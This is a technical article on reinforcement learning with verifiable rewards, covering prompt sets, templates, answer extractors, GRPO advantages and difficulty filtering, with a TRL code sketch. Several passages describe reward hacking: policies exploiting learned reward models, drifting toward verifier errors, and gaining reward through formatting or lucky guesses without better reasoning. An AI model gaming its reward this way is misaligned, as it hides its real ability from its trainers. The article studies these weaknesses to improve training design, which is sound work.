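# Verifier-based reward for language models: how prompts, scorers and format rules define a single-turn RL environment

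## A single-turn environment and how it produces a training signal

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is a way to train a language model using tasks that a program can grade automatically, typically math problems with known answers and programming problems with tests. The model writes a response to each problem, and the program scores the response, usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make responses like the high-scoring ones more likely.

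In a single-turn environment, the simplest arrangement, the model gets one prompt and writes one response, with no tools and no second try. The word "environment" comes from reinforcement learning on games and robots, where the world changes after every action, but here almost nothing changes. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes text generation as a decision process whose state is the question plus the text so far, with each new token (a word or piece of a word) joining the end. The designer therefore determines what the training rewards through only a few decisions: which problems to ask, how to present them, what form the response may take and how to score it.

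### From preference models to programmatic checks

Before RLVR, reinforcement learning on language models mostly meant reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of responses, and a second neural network, the reward model, is trained to predict which response they would prefer. Its prediction is the reward. This works for qualities that nobody knows how to write a program for, such as tact. But a reward model is only accurate on text similar to its training data. The policy (the language model being trained, seen as a probability distribution over responses) can drift into unfamiliar text that scores well but is bad. This is a form of reward hacking, which means gaining reward in a way the designer did not intend. The standard protection is a KL penalty, which lowers the objective as the policy's probabilities move away from those of a frozen reference model.

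The name RLVR comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe for turning a pretrained model into a useful assistant. The recipe kept the objective of human-feedback training, including the KL penalty, but replaced the reward model with a function that returned 10 for a verifiably correct response and 0 otherwise. Its prompt set held 29,946 problems: 7,473 from the grade-school mathematics collection GSM8K, 7,500 from the harder MATH collection, and 14,973 instructions with constraints that a script could check. Earlier work, which *Tulu 3* cites, had already trained models on their own correct solutions or on feedback from running code. The 8-billion-parameter model improved modestly, from 84.3 to 87.6 on GSM8K and from 42.0 to 43.7 on MATH, and its average over all benchmarks rose by 0.4 points. Adding a learned reward model's scores to the verifier's made the results noisier, and the verifier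 alone did better on GSM8K.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, made the method popular. The paper's first model, R1-Zero, went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, skipping the usual stage of imitating written demonstrations. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over the run. The reward was the sum of two rules with equal weight, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning inside designated tags. DeepSeek did not use neural reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen policies hack them in large-scale training, and because retraining them takes substantial computing resources. It used them for general requests, where no rule was available, but confined the preference-based reward to the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final reinforcement-learning stage,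 since longer use could lead to hacking.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how completely a programmatic check avoids the reward model's weakness. Liu and colleagues argue that a rule, unlike a learned model, does not become less accurate when the policy's text changes, so training can drop the KL penalty. Practice has largely followed them. For example, *GRPO Trainer* in TRL, Hugging Face's open-source training library, sets the penalty to zero by default. However, *Tulu 3* reports that average benchmark scores generally fell as the policy moved further from its starting point, even with a verifier as the reward. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, also stresses that a verifier is a program with its own failure modes. The argument for dropping the penalty seems right about learned models but too generous about rules, because the policy can still move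 toward whatever a rule gets wrong, even though the rule stays the same during training.

### The environment written out

A prompt set D is a collection of problems with their reference answers or tests, together with the frequency with which the trainer draws each one. A template T is the fixed text around a problem, such as a system message or an instruction to put the answer in a box. The policy π, with weights θ, reads the wrapped problem T(x) and writes a response y. A scorer R turns the problem and the response into a number. When the scorer checks correctness it is a verifier, and it usually works in two stages: an answer extractor finds the final answer in the text, and a comparison sets that answer against the reference. Training tries to maximize

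$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid T(x))}\,[R(x,y)]$$

This is the average score over problems drawn from D and over the responses the policy would write to them. The usual formula omits the template. *Hybrid-LoRA* (2026), for example, draws x from a dataset and y from the policy given x, and maximizes the expected reward. This notation is harmless, but it hides the choice of template inside x.

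With a reward of 0 or 1, the inner average is just the probability that the current policy's response to problem x earns the reward. This is the pass rate, p(x), and the objective becomes a weighted sum of pass rates:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_x D(x)\, p_\theta(x)$$

Each part of the environment affects this sum differently. D determines how much each problem counts. Suppose one policy passes problem a 90% of the time and problem b 10% of the time, while another passes them 30% and 60% of the time. If the trainer draws both problems equally often, the first policy scores 0.50 and the second 0.45. If it draws b four times out of five, the scores are 0.26 and 0.54, so the second policy now scores higher even though neither policy has changed.

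Changing the template from T to T′ changes the prompt from T(x) to T′(x), so the same weights define a different distribution over responses. This changes the pass rate and the direction in which training can most easily raise it. The scorer R determines which responses earn reward. If R checks only the contents of a box, a policy that solves every problem but never writes a box has a J of zero.

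### The same parts in code

TRL lets a user write all of this in about twenty lines. The sketch below sets up one arithmetic problem, but a real run would have thousands.

```python
import re
from datasets import Dataset
from trl import GRPOConfig, GRPOTrainer

ASK = "Compute the value. Put it in \\boxed{{}}.\n{q}"    # template T
rows = [("332.419 - 993.538 + 740.756", "79.637")]        # prompt set D
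data = Dataset.from_list(
    [{"prompt": ASK.format(q=q), "key": k} for q, k in rows])

def last_box(text):                                       # parser
    found = re.findall(r"\\boxed\{(.*?)\}", text)
    return found[-1] if found else None

def correct(completions, key, **kw):                      # verifier
    return [float(last_box(c) == k)
            for c, k in zip(completions, key)]

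def has_box(completions, **kw):                           # format reward
    return [float(last_box(c) is not None) for c in completions]

GRPOTrainer(
    model="Qwen/Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct",
    train_dataset=data,
    reward_funcs=[correct, has_box],
    args=GRPOConfig(num_generations=8, reward_weights=[1.0, 0.2]),
).train()
```

The dataset is D, the string `ASK` is T, and the weighted list of functions is R. The parser is the answer extractor. Its search pattern stops at the first closing brace, so a boxed `\frac{1}{2}` comes out as `\frac{1`, and a correct answer scores zero on correctness. The example reward function in Hugging Face's documentation uses the same pattern but takes the first box, while this sketch takes the last. A response that boxes an intermediate result and then the correct final answer would therefore pass in this sketch but fail with Hugging Face's function.

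The weights on correctness and format are also part of the objective. Here R is 1.2 for a correct boxed answer, 0.2 for a wrong boxed answer and 0 for a response without a box, so a wrong answer in a box scores higher than a correct one in plain text. Other systems weight format differently. One reward function in NVIDIA's *nemo_rl.environments.rewards* gives format 10% of the total by default, while R1-Zero gives it half.

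Other libraries divide the environment differently but need the same pieces. The older interface of verifiers, a library from the company Prime Intellect, had separate objects for the dataset, the parser and the weighted rewards. In July 2026, Prime Intellect announced *verifiers v1*, which froze that interface and moved the problems and their scoring into a "taskset". In its demonstration task, the model adds a number to itself and gets the reward only if its entire last reply equals the reference answer, so a reply of "The answer is 4" to "What is 2 + 2?" fails. The demonstration in *tinker_cookbook.rl.ProblemEnv*, part of the documentation for Thinking Machines' training toolkit, accepts any response that contains the reference answer, so "14" passes when the answer is 4. Both are toy examples meant to show the interface and shouldn't be used for training as they stand, but they show how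 easily a one-line comparison can be too strict or too lenient.

### Groups, advantages and GRPO

The training algorithm has to compare each score with a baseline, because a reward of 1 is more informative on a problem that the policy almost never solves than on one it always solves. The older standard algorithm, PPO (proximal policy optimization), trains an additional neural network to predict the expected reward. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, works without that network by comparing each response's score with the scores of other responses to the same prompt. *DeepSeekMath* used a learned reward model to produce the scores, and DeepSeek-R1 later used GRPO with rule-based scoring.

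One training step goes as follows. The trainer draws a prompt and samples G responses from the current policy, and these make up the group. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 responses per prompt, *DeepSeek-R1* used 16, and TRL's default is 8. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on these methods, points out, GRPO often runs with far more samples per prompt than PPO because the comparison within the group is all it has to go on. The scorer then assigns the rewards r₁ to r_G, and the algorithm computes an advantage for each response:

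$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Every token of response i receives the same advantage A_i. The update makes these tokens more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. Clipping limits how much a single update can gain by changing a token's probability. Because all tokens share one advantage, the update also discourages correct intermediate steps in a failed response and encourages mistakes in a passing one.

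For rewards of 0 and 1 the formula simplifies. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, notes that such a reward has mean p and variance p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate. Substituting these gives

$$A_{\text{pass}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}, \qquad A_{\text{fail}} = -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

At a pass rate of 10%, a success gets an advantage of +3 and a failure gets −0.33. At 90%, a success gets +0.33 and a failure gets −3. Training therefore strongly reinforces rare successes and strongly discourages rare failures. If all the responses in a group receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the problem provides no training signal in that step.

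Dividing by the standard deviation is disputed. Liu and colleagues show that it gives extra weight to problems that are almost always or almost never solved, and their variant, Dr. GRPO, omits it. Omitting it changes the size of the advantages but not their sign, so the advantages in the example below have the same signs under either version.

### Eight responses and three scorers

The problem from the code, 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, has the value 79.637. Suppose the policy writes eight responses to it. Two put 79.637 in a box, two state 79.637 as the final answer in plain text, one boxes 79.64, and the other three are wrong by any standard. Three scorers then grade this same group, each giving only 0 or 1 and no format reward.

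The first scorer reads only boxed answers and requires an exact match. It passes two responses, so p is 0.25. The second also reads answers in plain text and still requires an exact match. It passes four, so p is 0.5. The third reads only boxed answers but allows a relative error of 10⁻⁴, which for this problem is about 0.008 either side of the reference. The rounded answer is off by 0.003, so it passes too, and p is 0.375.

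| Response | Exact, box only | Exact, box or plain text | Box only, tolerance 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 79.637 in a box (2 responses) | +1.73 | +1.00 | +1.29 |
| 79.637 in plain text (2) | −0.58 | +1.00 | −0.77 |
| 79.64 in a box (1) | −0.58 | −1.00 | +1.29 |
| Wrong value (3) | −0.58 | −1.00 | −0.77 |
| Pass rate | 2/8 | 4/8 | 3/8 |

(These values use the standard deviation of the group itself. Software that divides by G − 1 when estimating it would give slightly smaller ones, for example +1.62 and −0.54 in the first column.)

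The text of the responses is identical in every column, but in the two middle rows the scorer determines whether a response is reinforced or discouraged. The second scorer reinforces the correct answer in plain text, while the other two discourage it exactly as much as a wrong answer. The first two scorers discourage the rounded answer, but the third gives it the same +1.29 as the exact one.

The first column also shows how reward can rise without better arithmetic. If the policy learned only to box the answers it already gets right, its pass rate would rise from 2/8 to 4/8. A template instruction to box answers could have the same effect before training starts.

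Whether any of these verdicts is a mistake depends on what the designer wanted. Gupta and Joshi distinguish the reward the designer intends from the reward the verifier emits. They define the false-positive rate as the probability that a wrong response is rewarded, and the false-negative rate as the probability that a correct response is not. If the designer wants the exact value in any form, four of the eight responses are correct. The first scorer rejects two of those four, a false-negative rate of 50% on this group, and has no false positives. The second makes no errors here. The third rejects two of the four correct responses and passes one of the four wrong ones.

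If the designer would have accepted two decimal places, 79.64 is a correct response, so the third scorer has no false positives and both exact scorers have one more false negative. An error rate always depends on a decision about what counts as correct, and people do not always write that decision down. In Prime Intellect's *Environments*, a guide to the newer verifiers interface, a user can change the tolerance on the command line, which changes R and therefore the objective.

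A scorer that reads plain text has to identify which number is the answer. A worked solution to this problem will probably contain −661.119, the result of the first subtraction, and it may mention 79.637 only to reject it. Reading more text recovers correct answers that a box-only scorer misses, but it also gives a wrong response more ways to pass, so the second scorer is not necessarily the best one. Real verifiers vary widely in this respect. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, four configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same mathematically equivalent rewrites.

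Mroueh analyzes how repeated training on these verdicts changes the policy, using GRPO with a KL penalty and the idealized assumption that each round of training reaches its exact optimum. The resulting policy multiplies the reference probability of every accepted response by one factor and that of every rejected response by a smaller one. The pass rate ends above the reference model's and gets closer to 1 as the penalty weakens, but accepted responses keep the same probabilities relative to one another. Gupta and Joshi observe that the analysis holds for any binary reward, so GRPO amplifies false positives along with everything else the scorer accepts.

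The same reasoning applies to the third scorer, assuming the eight responses fairly represent the policy's probabilities. Exact and rounded boxed answers start at a ratio of two to one and keep it. With a weak penalty, the pass rate under this scorer would be near 100%, but about a third of the responses would give 79.64. Exact answers would rise from half of the responses to about two thirds, and plain-text answers would almost disappear. Under the first scorer, nearly all responses would be exact despite its many false negatives, because the policy already produced a boxed form of the right answer that training could make more common.

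In real training, the policy uses one set of weights for all problems, so a habit learned on one carries over to others. For example, if the policy rounds to two decimals and the relative tolerance is 10⁻⁴, its answer of 79.64 passes when the correct value is 79.637, but 0.64 fails when the correct value is 0.637. Whether the policy learns to round this way therefore depends partly on how many problems in D have large answers.

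## Which problems are in the prompt set and how often they teach anything

The policy doesn't learn from every problem the trainer draws. When the responses to a problem all pass or all fail (a zero-variance group), they give no training signal, but the trainer still has to generate them, and generation usually takes more compute time than any other part of a training step. Most methods for choosing problems try to avoid this waste, and many also change what training rewards.

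### The chance that a group is informative

Suppose the policy passes a problem with probability p and the trainer samples G independent responses. They all pass with probability p^G and all fail with probability (1 − p)^G. The group is informative in every other case, which has probability

$$U_G(p) = 1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

| Pass rate | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
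| 0.1 or 0.9 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| 0.001 or 0.999 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

A problem that the policy solves 1% of the time gives a signal in about one out of thirteen groups of eight responses, so the trainer generates roughly 100 responses for each informative group. Larger groups don't reduce the number of responses needed to find a rare success, because the chance of at least one success in 64 responses is the same whether they form one group or eight.

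The formula assumes a reward of 0 or 1. If the scorer also rewards formatting, a group of eight wrong answers can still teach the policy something when only some of them are boxed, but it teaches only the boxing format.

*ThinkPrior* (Sha, Zhai and Zhao, 2026) shows that the squared advantages add up to the same total in every informative group of a given size. Measured by this total, hard problems differ from medium ones only in how often they give a signal. Individual advantages still depend on how the group splits. For G = 8, *Beyond Variance* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2026) calculates that a lone success gets an advantage of +2.65 and a lone failure gets −2.65, while in an evenly split group every response gets +1 or −1.

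Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) measured how often problems produce zero-variance groups in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*. They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on 1,023 MATH problems in five runs, with groups of eight. An earlier study had sorted most of these problems into 586 "easy", 159 "learnable" and 156 "unlearnable". The unlearnable problems produced zero-variance groups in 68.2% of their appearances, the learnable ones in 53.2% and the easy ones in 21.3%. Each problem appeared about 6.7 times per run, so an unlearnable problem contributed to about two updates per run on average and an easy one to about five.

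### The extra weight on hard and easy problems

To calculate the extra weight that dividing by the standard deviation gives to very hard and very easy problems, write ∇p for the gradient of the pass rate, which is the direction in weight space that raises p fastest. Making a passing response more likely moves the weights by ∇p/p on average, and making a failing response more likely moves them by −∇p/(1 − p). In a group with m passes, the advantages are √((G − m)/m) for the passes and −√(m/(G − m)) for the failures. Multiplying these together and averaging over the group gives

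$$\mathbb{E}[\text{update} \mid m] = \frac{\sqrt{m(G-m)}}{G\,p(1-p)}\,\nabla p$$

In a very large group, m is close to Gp, so the factor in front of ∇p becomes 1/√(p(1 − p)). This is the derivative of 2 arcsin √p. Idealized GRPO therefore maximizes

$$\sum_x D(x)\; 2\arcsin\sqrt{p_\theta(x)}$$

instead of the plain sum of pass rates. Okonkwo, Nomand and colleagues (2026), in *Prompts Live on an Arc*, credit this result to Davis and Recht (2025) and extend it to groups of finite size. "Idealized" means that the derivation leaves out clipping, the KL penalty and differences in response length.

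The arcsine curve is steep at both ends and flatter in the middle. Raising a pass rate from 1% to 11%, or from 89% to 99%, adds 2.4 times as much to this objective as raising it from 45% to 55%. Under the plain sum, all three add the same amount.

At realistic group sizes the effect is much smaller. The next table gives the average factor on ∇p, including the zeros from zero-variance groups.

| Pass rate | No division | Division, G = 8 | Division, very large G |
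|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 1.86 | 2.00 |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 0.88 | 2.33 | 3.33 |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 0.88 | 2.61 | 10.05 |

For a very large group, a problem with a 1% pass rate gets five times the weight of one with a 50% pass rate. For a group of eight, it gets only 1.4 times the weight, because most groups for the harder problem contribute nothing and the weighting factor can never exceed √(G − 1), or about 2.65. Consistent with this, Chakma and colleagues found that, among informative groups, the division scaled up updates on the unlearnable problems about 17% more than updates on the easy ones. The arcsine result therefore gets the direction of the bias right, but the idealized version greatly exaggerates its size for the hardest and easiest problems.

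### Choosing a difficulty before training

The simplest way to get useful pass rates is to pick a dataset of suitable difficulty. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train ten base models, which were pretrained but not instruction-tuned. They sampled eight responses per problem and gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, with no reward for format. They built three sets of about 8,000 problems each, using MATH's difficulty levels of 1 to 5: easy (GSM8K plus MATH level 1), medium (MATH levels 1 to 4) and hard (MATH levels 3 to 5).

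Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B are similar in size, but problem difficulty affected them in opposite ways when they were trained on the three sets. Mistral did worse as the problems got harder. On the hard set, its responses became much longer with no gain in accuracy, and training collapsed. Qwen did worse as the problems got easier, and its responses got shorter on the easy set.

The formula for informative groups suggests why. Before training, Mistral solved 21.2% of the test problems in GSM8K and 4.2% of those in MATH-500, while Qwen solved 88.2% and 64.6%. If these scores are roughly the average pass rates, at most 85% of Mistral's groups would be informative on problems like GSM8K's and at most 29% on problems like MATH-500's. For Qwen the limits are 63% and 97%. These are upper limits because differences in pass rate between problems can only lower the share. The explanation is probably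 incomplete, since the easy set consists mostly of grade-school word problems and so differs from the others in more than difficulty.

A more precise method is to sample responses from the policy itself and filter by the result. This sets D(x) to zero for the rejected problems, so they drop out of the objective for the whole run, and it costs one round of generation. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tested this on the MATH training set with eight responses per problem. Easy problems passed all eight times, hard ones never passed and medium ones fell in between. The study then trained three models with GRPO on each subset and averaged their scores over five mathematics benchmarks:

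| Starting model | Before training | All problems | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 30.91 | 37.63 | 33.57 | 38.08 | 31.88 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.13 | 46.68 | 42.99 | 47.64 | 35.45 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct | 21.30 | 20.81 | 20.80 | 21.29 | 19.74 |

Training only on hard problems was clearly a bad choice for the two Qwen models. The advantage of medium problems over the full set is much less convincing. One of the five benchmarks is AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems, so solving one more adds 0.67 points to the average. Both Qwen models solved one more AIME problem after training on medium problems than after training on the full set, which accounts for all of the smaller model's lead and most of the larger one's. The study also defines "medium" in two ways, one of which includes problems that were solved in all eight attempts.

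Hard problems can do harm as well as waste responses. When a response to a hard problem finally earns a reward, it may be a lucky guess. In this study, for example, the rewarded response to one geometry problem was just the number 40 in a box. Some problems look hard only because the reference answer is wrong.

#### How reliable a difficulty label is

Labels from eight responses depend a lot on luck. The policy has a 43% chance of failing all eight tries on a problem it solves 10% of the time, and a 17% chance on one it solves 20% of the time. Chakma and colleagues fitted a statistical model of this effect to their 1,023 problems, counting a problem as difficult if at most 10% of its responses passed. They defined the agreement between two separate evaluations of the same language model as the number of problems in both difficult sets divided by the number in either. Agreement was 0.63 with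 8 responses per problem and 0.73 with 16. It takes about 40 responses to reach 0.80 and a projected 242 to reach 0.90. To test the statistical model, they predicted the agreement at 40 and 64 responses before collecting the data, and both measurements fell within the predicted ranges.

The rule for combining runs mattered even more. To be labeled "unlearnable", a problem had to be difficult but have earned some reward during training. The original rule removed a problem if it went unrewarded in at least one of the five runs, which left 74 of the same 292 difficult problems. Removing only problems that went unrewarded in all five runs left 228. Of the 218 problems the original rule had removed, the policy later solved 116 at least once in 128 tries.

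The unlearnable problems did improve, but at about a third of the rate of the learnable ones. A shortage of informative groups explains only part of this gap, because 35 of the 156 unlearnable problems had at least as many informative groups as the average learnable problem and still improved slowly.

This noise had little effect on the trained models. Chakma and colleagues removed the 218 problems flagged as difficult in every run, which made up 21% of the set but only 5% of the expected informative groups. Accuracy on 500 held-out problems was 31.2%, compared with 31.4% after training on the full set. Removing all 404 problems flagged in at least one run eliminated 28% of the informative groups and gave 31.0%, while removing 404 random problems gave 30.8%. The experiment was too small to detect differences of less than about half a point. For a model like this one, dropping the hardest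 problems looks like a reasonable way to reduce the amount of generation, but there is no sign that it produces a better model.

### Discarding groups during training

*DAPO* (2025), an open training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, filters groups of responses during training and leaves the prompt set unchanged. Its method, called dynamic sampling, generates 16 responses per problem, discards every group that is all correct or all wrong, and keeps drawing problems until the batch is full. The filter adapts automatically to the current policy, which matters because the share of problems with all-correct groups keeps growing during training.

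Dynamic sampling, unlike an offline filter, leaves the objective almost unchanged. The groups it discards would have contributed zero to the update, so discarding them only stops those zeros from diluting the average. If 40% of groups are informative, the expected update becomes 2.5 times as large but points in the same direction. Okonkwo and colleagues prove the general result. With a KL penalty, however, zero-variance groups still pull the policy toward the reference model, and discarding them removes that pull. This exception doesn't apply to DAPO, which uses no KL penalty.

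In DAPO's experiments with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, plain GRPO scored 30 on AIME 2024 and the full recipe scored 50. Dynamic sampling was added last and raised the score from 42 to 50, though its measured effect might have been larger or smaller if it had been added earlier. Since dynamic sampling leaves the objective unchanged, the gain probably comes from having more informative groups in each update, which requires generating extra responses.

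Okonkwo and colleagues compared dynamic sampling with plain GRPO over 300 updates. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, dynamic sampling generated 2.9 times as many responses and scored 1.7 points higher on average. On a 7-billion-parameter model, it generated 2.4 times as many and scored 1.6 points higher. Because both methods got the same number of updates, the comparison doesn't show which is better when both generate the same number of responses. *DAPO* argues that the extra responses add less time than their number suggests, since a few very long responses often determine how long a generation step takes, and reports reaching the same performance sooner with dynamic sampling.

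### Predicting difficulty

A trainer can avoid some of the discarded responses by predicting which problems will be informative. Sha and colleagues get their first predictions from a smaller model, which answers every problem 16 times before training. Their method turns each problem's result into a rough estimate of the policy's pass rate, given the weight of about four observations, and then updates the estimate with the policy's own results. It ranks problems by their chance of producing an informative group, averaged over the uncertainty in the estimate. A problem with a well-established pass rate of 50% therefore ranks above one whose 50% estimate rests on little data.

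In a test with 250 problems, adding this ranking to dynamic sampling cut generation from 8,256 to 7,381 responses per run, or 10.6%, with the same average accuracy on MATH-500. To save those 875 responses, the smaller model first had to generate 4,000. Its responses take less compute, but the method is still most useful to someone who plans to reuse the estimates over several runs.

Predictions also go out of date as the policy improves. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Train at the Moving Edge*, found that problems selected from past results soon gave weaker gradients than problems checked against the current policy. Their method first narrows the pool using past results. It then measures how uncertain the current model is about the words of each problem, in one quick pass without generating responses, and keeps the more uncertain half. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this method used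 3.1 million responses and scored 48.8 on average, while dynamic sampling used 7.6 million and scored 48.4.

Prediction changes the objective, because the trainer now draws some problems more often than others. If it gives a problem with pass rate p the weight w(p), the result from Okonkwo and colleagues says that idealized GRPO maximizes the sum over problems of

$$F(p) = \int_0^{p} \frac{w(u)}{\sqrt{u(1-u)}}\,du$$

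With equal weights, this gives back the arcsine. If the trainer draws only problems with pass rates close to 50%, F rises sharply around 50% and is nearly flat elsewhere. Training then roughly maximizes the number of problems that the policy solves more than half the time, and raising a pass rate from 90% to 99% barely increases F. A sampler that targets 50% is therefore risky when reliability is the main goal, even though it wastes the fewest responses.

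### Curricula and generated problems

A curriculum changes D over time, typically from easier to harder problems. Some curricula follow a fixed schedule, and others adapt to the policy's performance. AdaRFT, for example, adjusts a target difficulty according to the policy's recent rewards. In a comparison by Okonkwo and colleagues, who were testing a rival method, AdaRFT gained 0.5 points over uniform sampling for the same number of responses, while the best existing prediction method gained about 1.5. A curriculum has no single objective, because each stage rewards success on a different mixture of problems. Once the easy problems are gone, the reward no longer depends on how well the policy does on them, so that performance can decline without lowering the reward.

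A fixed dataset also runs out of problems of the right difficulty. *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by generating problems with programs. It has 400 small environments, such as sorting a list, multiplying integers or solving a Sudoku, each with a problem generator, a verifier and a difficulty setting. For sorting, a higher setting means a longer list.

Every environment starts at difficulty 0, and the trainer samples difficulty levels uniformly from a range. Once it has enough responses at the top level, it raises that level by one if at least 90% of them are correct. The range has a maximum width, so the lowest levels eventually drop out.

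The team compared this adaptive rule with fixed ranges by training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on sorting and on multiplication. With levels 0 to 1, the share of informative groups fell to zero once the model had mastered those levels, and learning stopped. With levels 0 to 100, some groups stayed informative, but far fewer than under the adaptive rule. The adaptive rule did as well as or better than levels 0 to 20, even though that range exactly matched the difficulty of the test problems. When the team trained on 256 environments together, the top level after 400 steps ranged from 0 to 12 across environments, so no single fixed range would have suited them all.

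The paper's main result comes from further training a 1.5-billion-parameter model that its developers had already trained on about 136,000 problems until it stopped improving. Training on the 400 environments raised its average over six benchmarks by 3.37 points in about 1,100 GPU hours. Continuing on the old problems raised it by 0.49 points in 3,600 GPU hours. This comparison changes both the problems and the way difficulty adapts, so it can't show how much the adaptation contributed. The experiments with fixed difficulty ranges are better evidence of the adaptation's effect.

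Generating problems shifts much of the work from collecting answers to writing programs. All 400 environments were built by hand because language models, when tried, often produced ambiguous questions or unreliable verifiers. The objective also becomes harder to state because D depends on the policy's progress. D also covers only tasks for which someone can write both a generator and a checker.

### Choosing problems to suit the scorer

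All of these methods rely on the pass rate, which depends on what the scorer accepts and can differ from the probability that the policy can solve the problem. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a blind guess has an expected reward of 0.25. In groups of eight, guessing produces an informative group 90% of the time, so every method that selects for mixed results would treat the question as good training material. The update then reinforces whatever reasoning came before the right letter.

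Guessing also makes the reward noisier when a policy can solve some such questions. If it can solve 20% of them and guesses on the rest with a 25% chance of being right, it passes 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 40% of the time, and half of the rewarded responses are guesses.

One solution is to remove these questions. For its reasoning model Kimi k1.5 (2025), the Kimi Team excluded multiple-choice, true-or-false and proof questions. It also had a model guess answers without reasoning and dropped a problem if at least one of eight guesses was right. With random guessing, this test would remove a four-option question 90% of the time and a true-or-false question almost always.

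Another solution is to rewrite the problem. *DAPO* found expressions and formulas hard to compare reliably, so it selected and transformed problems until every answer was an integer. If the original answer had the form (a + √b)/c, a language model changed the question to ask for a + b + c. The resulting set has about 17,000 problems, and the scorer only has to compare two integers.

This makes scoring simpler but changes the question slightly. The correct answer (3 + √5)/2 becomes 10, but so does the wrong answer (1 + √6)/3, so the scorer accepts both. The policy also has to write the answer in exactly the expected form before adding, and a mistake there loses the whole reward. A blind guess passes 0.1% of the time when the answer could be any integer from 0 to 999, but sums of small coefficients are easier to guess.

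### What selection leaves out

Offline filters remove problems the policy can't solve yet, which are often the ones a developer most wants it to learn. These problems stay excluded even if training later makes some of them solvable. Dynamic sampling keeps them in the pool, so a first success can still produce a large positive advantage, although the trainer may have to discard many groups before then.

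Removing problems that the policy always solves has a less obvious drawback. If the policy starts to forget how to solve them, its reward does not fall. Dynamic sampling keeps drawing these problems, and a single failure among eight responses gets an advantage of −2.65, so responses that seem wasted on easy problems also help catch regressions.

A pass rate doesn't show whether the policy partly understands a problem or partly remembers its answer from pretraining. Keeping only problems that the scorer can grade excludes tasks such as proofs, explanations, questions with several good answers and questions where the right response is that no answer exists. In a prompt set like DAPO's, every problem has an integer answer, so the reward never penalizes the policy for assuming that every question has one.

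## Prompt templates, format rules and length limits

A correct answer earns credit only if the scorer can find it, so a designer has to decide which format the template sets, which ones the scorer can read and which one earns a reward of its own. These formats often differ. For example, the R1-Zero template has one pair of tags for the reasoning and another for the answer. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a format reward for the reasoning tags, while its accuracy check on math problems requires the final answer in a specified place, such as a box.

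Example code in training libraries has wider gaps between the prompt and the reward. In a sample environment from Prime Intellect, the system message only tells the model to think step by step and then answer, but the reward includes a term with weight 0.2 for putting the reasoning in tags, which the message never mentions. A model gets this reward from the start if it already writes such tags, but otherwise it may never get it. The demonstration from Thinking Machines counts any non-empty response as well formatted.

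### How a template sets the starting point

A base model has learned to continue text, so when it gets a bare question it may write more questions instead of an answer. Liu and colleagues gave 500 MATH problems to six base models and used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether each response tried to answer. The Llama and DeepSeek models answered more often with R1-Zero's template than with no template. The Qwen2.5 models did best with no template, answering every question.

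The template also had a large effect on accuracy. The next table shows average scores on five mathematics benchmarks for two Qwen models with specialized mathematical pretraining. The "Qwen template" consists of chat markers and an instruction to reason step by step and box the final answer.

| Prompt | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| R1 template | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| Four worked examples | 19.7 | 23.8 |
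| Qwen template | 24.2 | 26.5 |
| No template | 33.1 | 38.2 |

The larger model can do mathematics despite the 0.0, because the same weights score 38.2 on the bare questions. Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's developers pretrained these models on questions followed directly by their answers. A bare question would then resemble the pretraining data, unlike a description of a conversation with tags. This is a guess about private training data, but it fits the results well.

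Training depends on how often sampled responses earn reward. The benchmark scores indicate this only roughly, because they come from always taking the most probable next token. If the larger model's pass rate stayed near zero under sampling, almost no group would be informative, whichever problems were chosen.

### Recovering from a bad template

Liu and colleagues then trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model with each of the three templates on four question sets: a diverse mix of 57,000 problems, the 12,000 problems of MATH, 8,000 grade-school problems from GSM8K, and 2,000 basic arithmetic problems. They used Dr. GRPO, the variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

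With a suitable question set, training raised the average to about 40% with or without a template. The starting averages were 7.9% with the R1 template, 24.2% with the Qwen template and 33.1% with no template, so training added roughly 32, 16 and 7 points respectively. Liu and colleagues conclude that an unsuitable template destroys ability that training then rebuilds, and that large gains from reinforcement learning alone deserve some caution.

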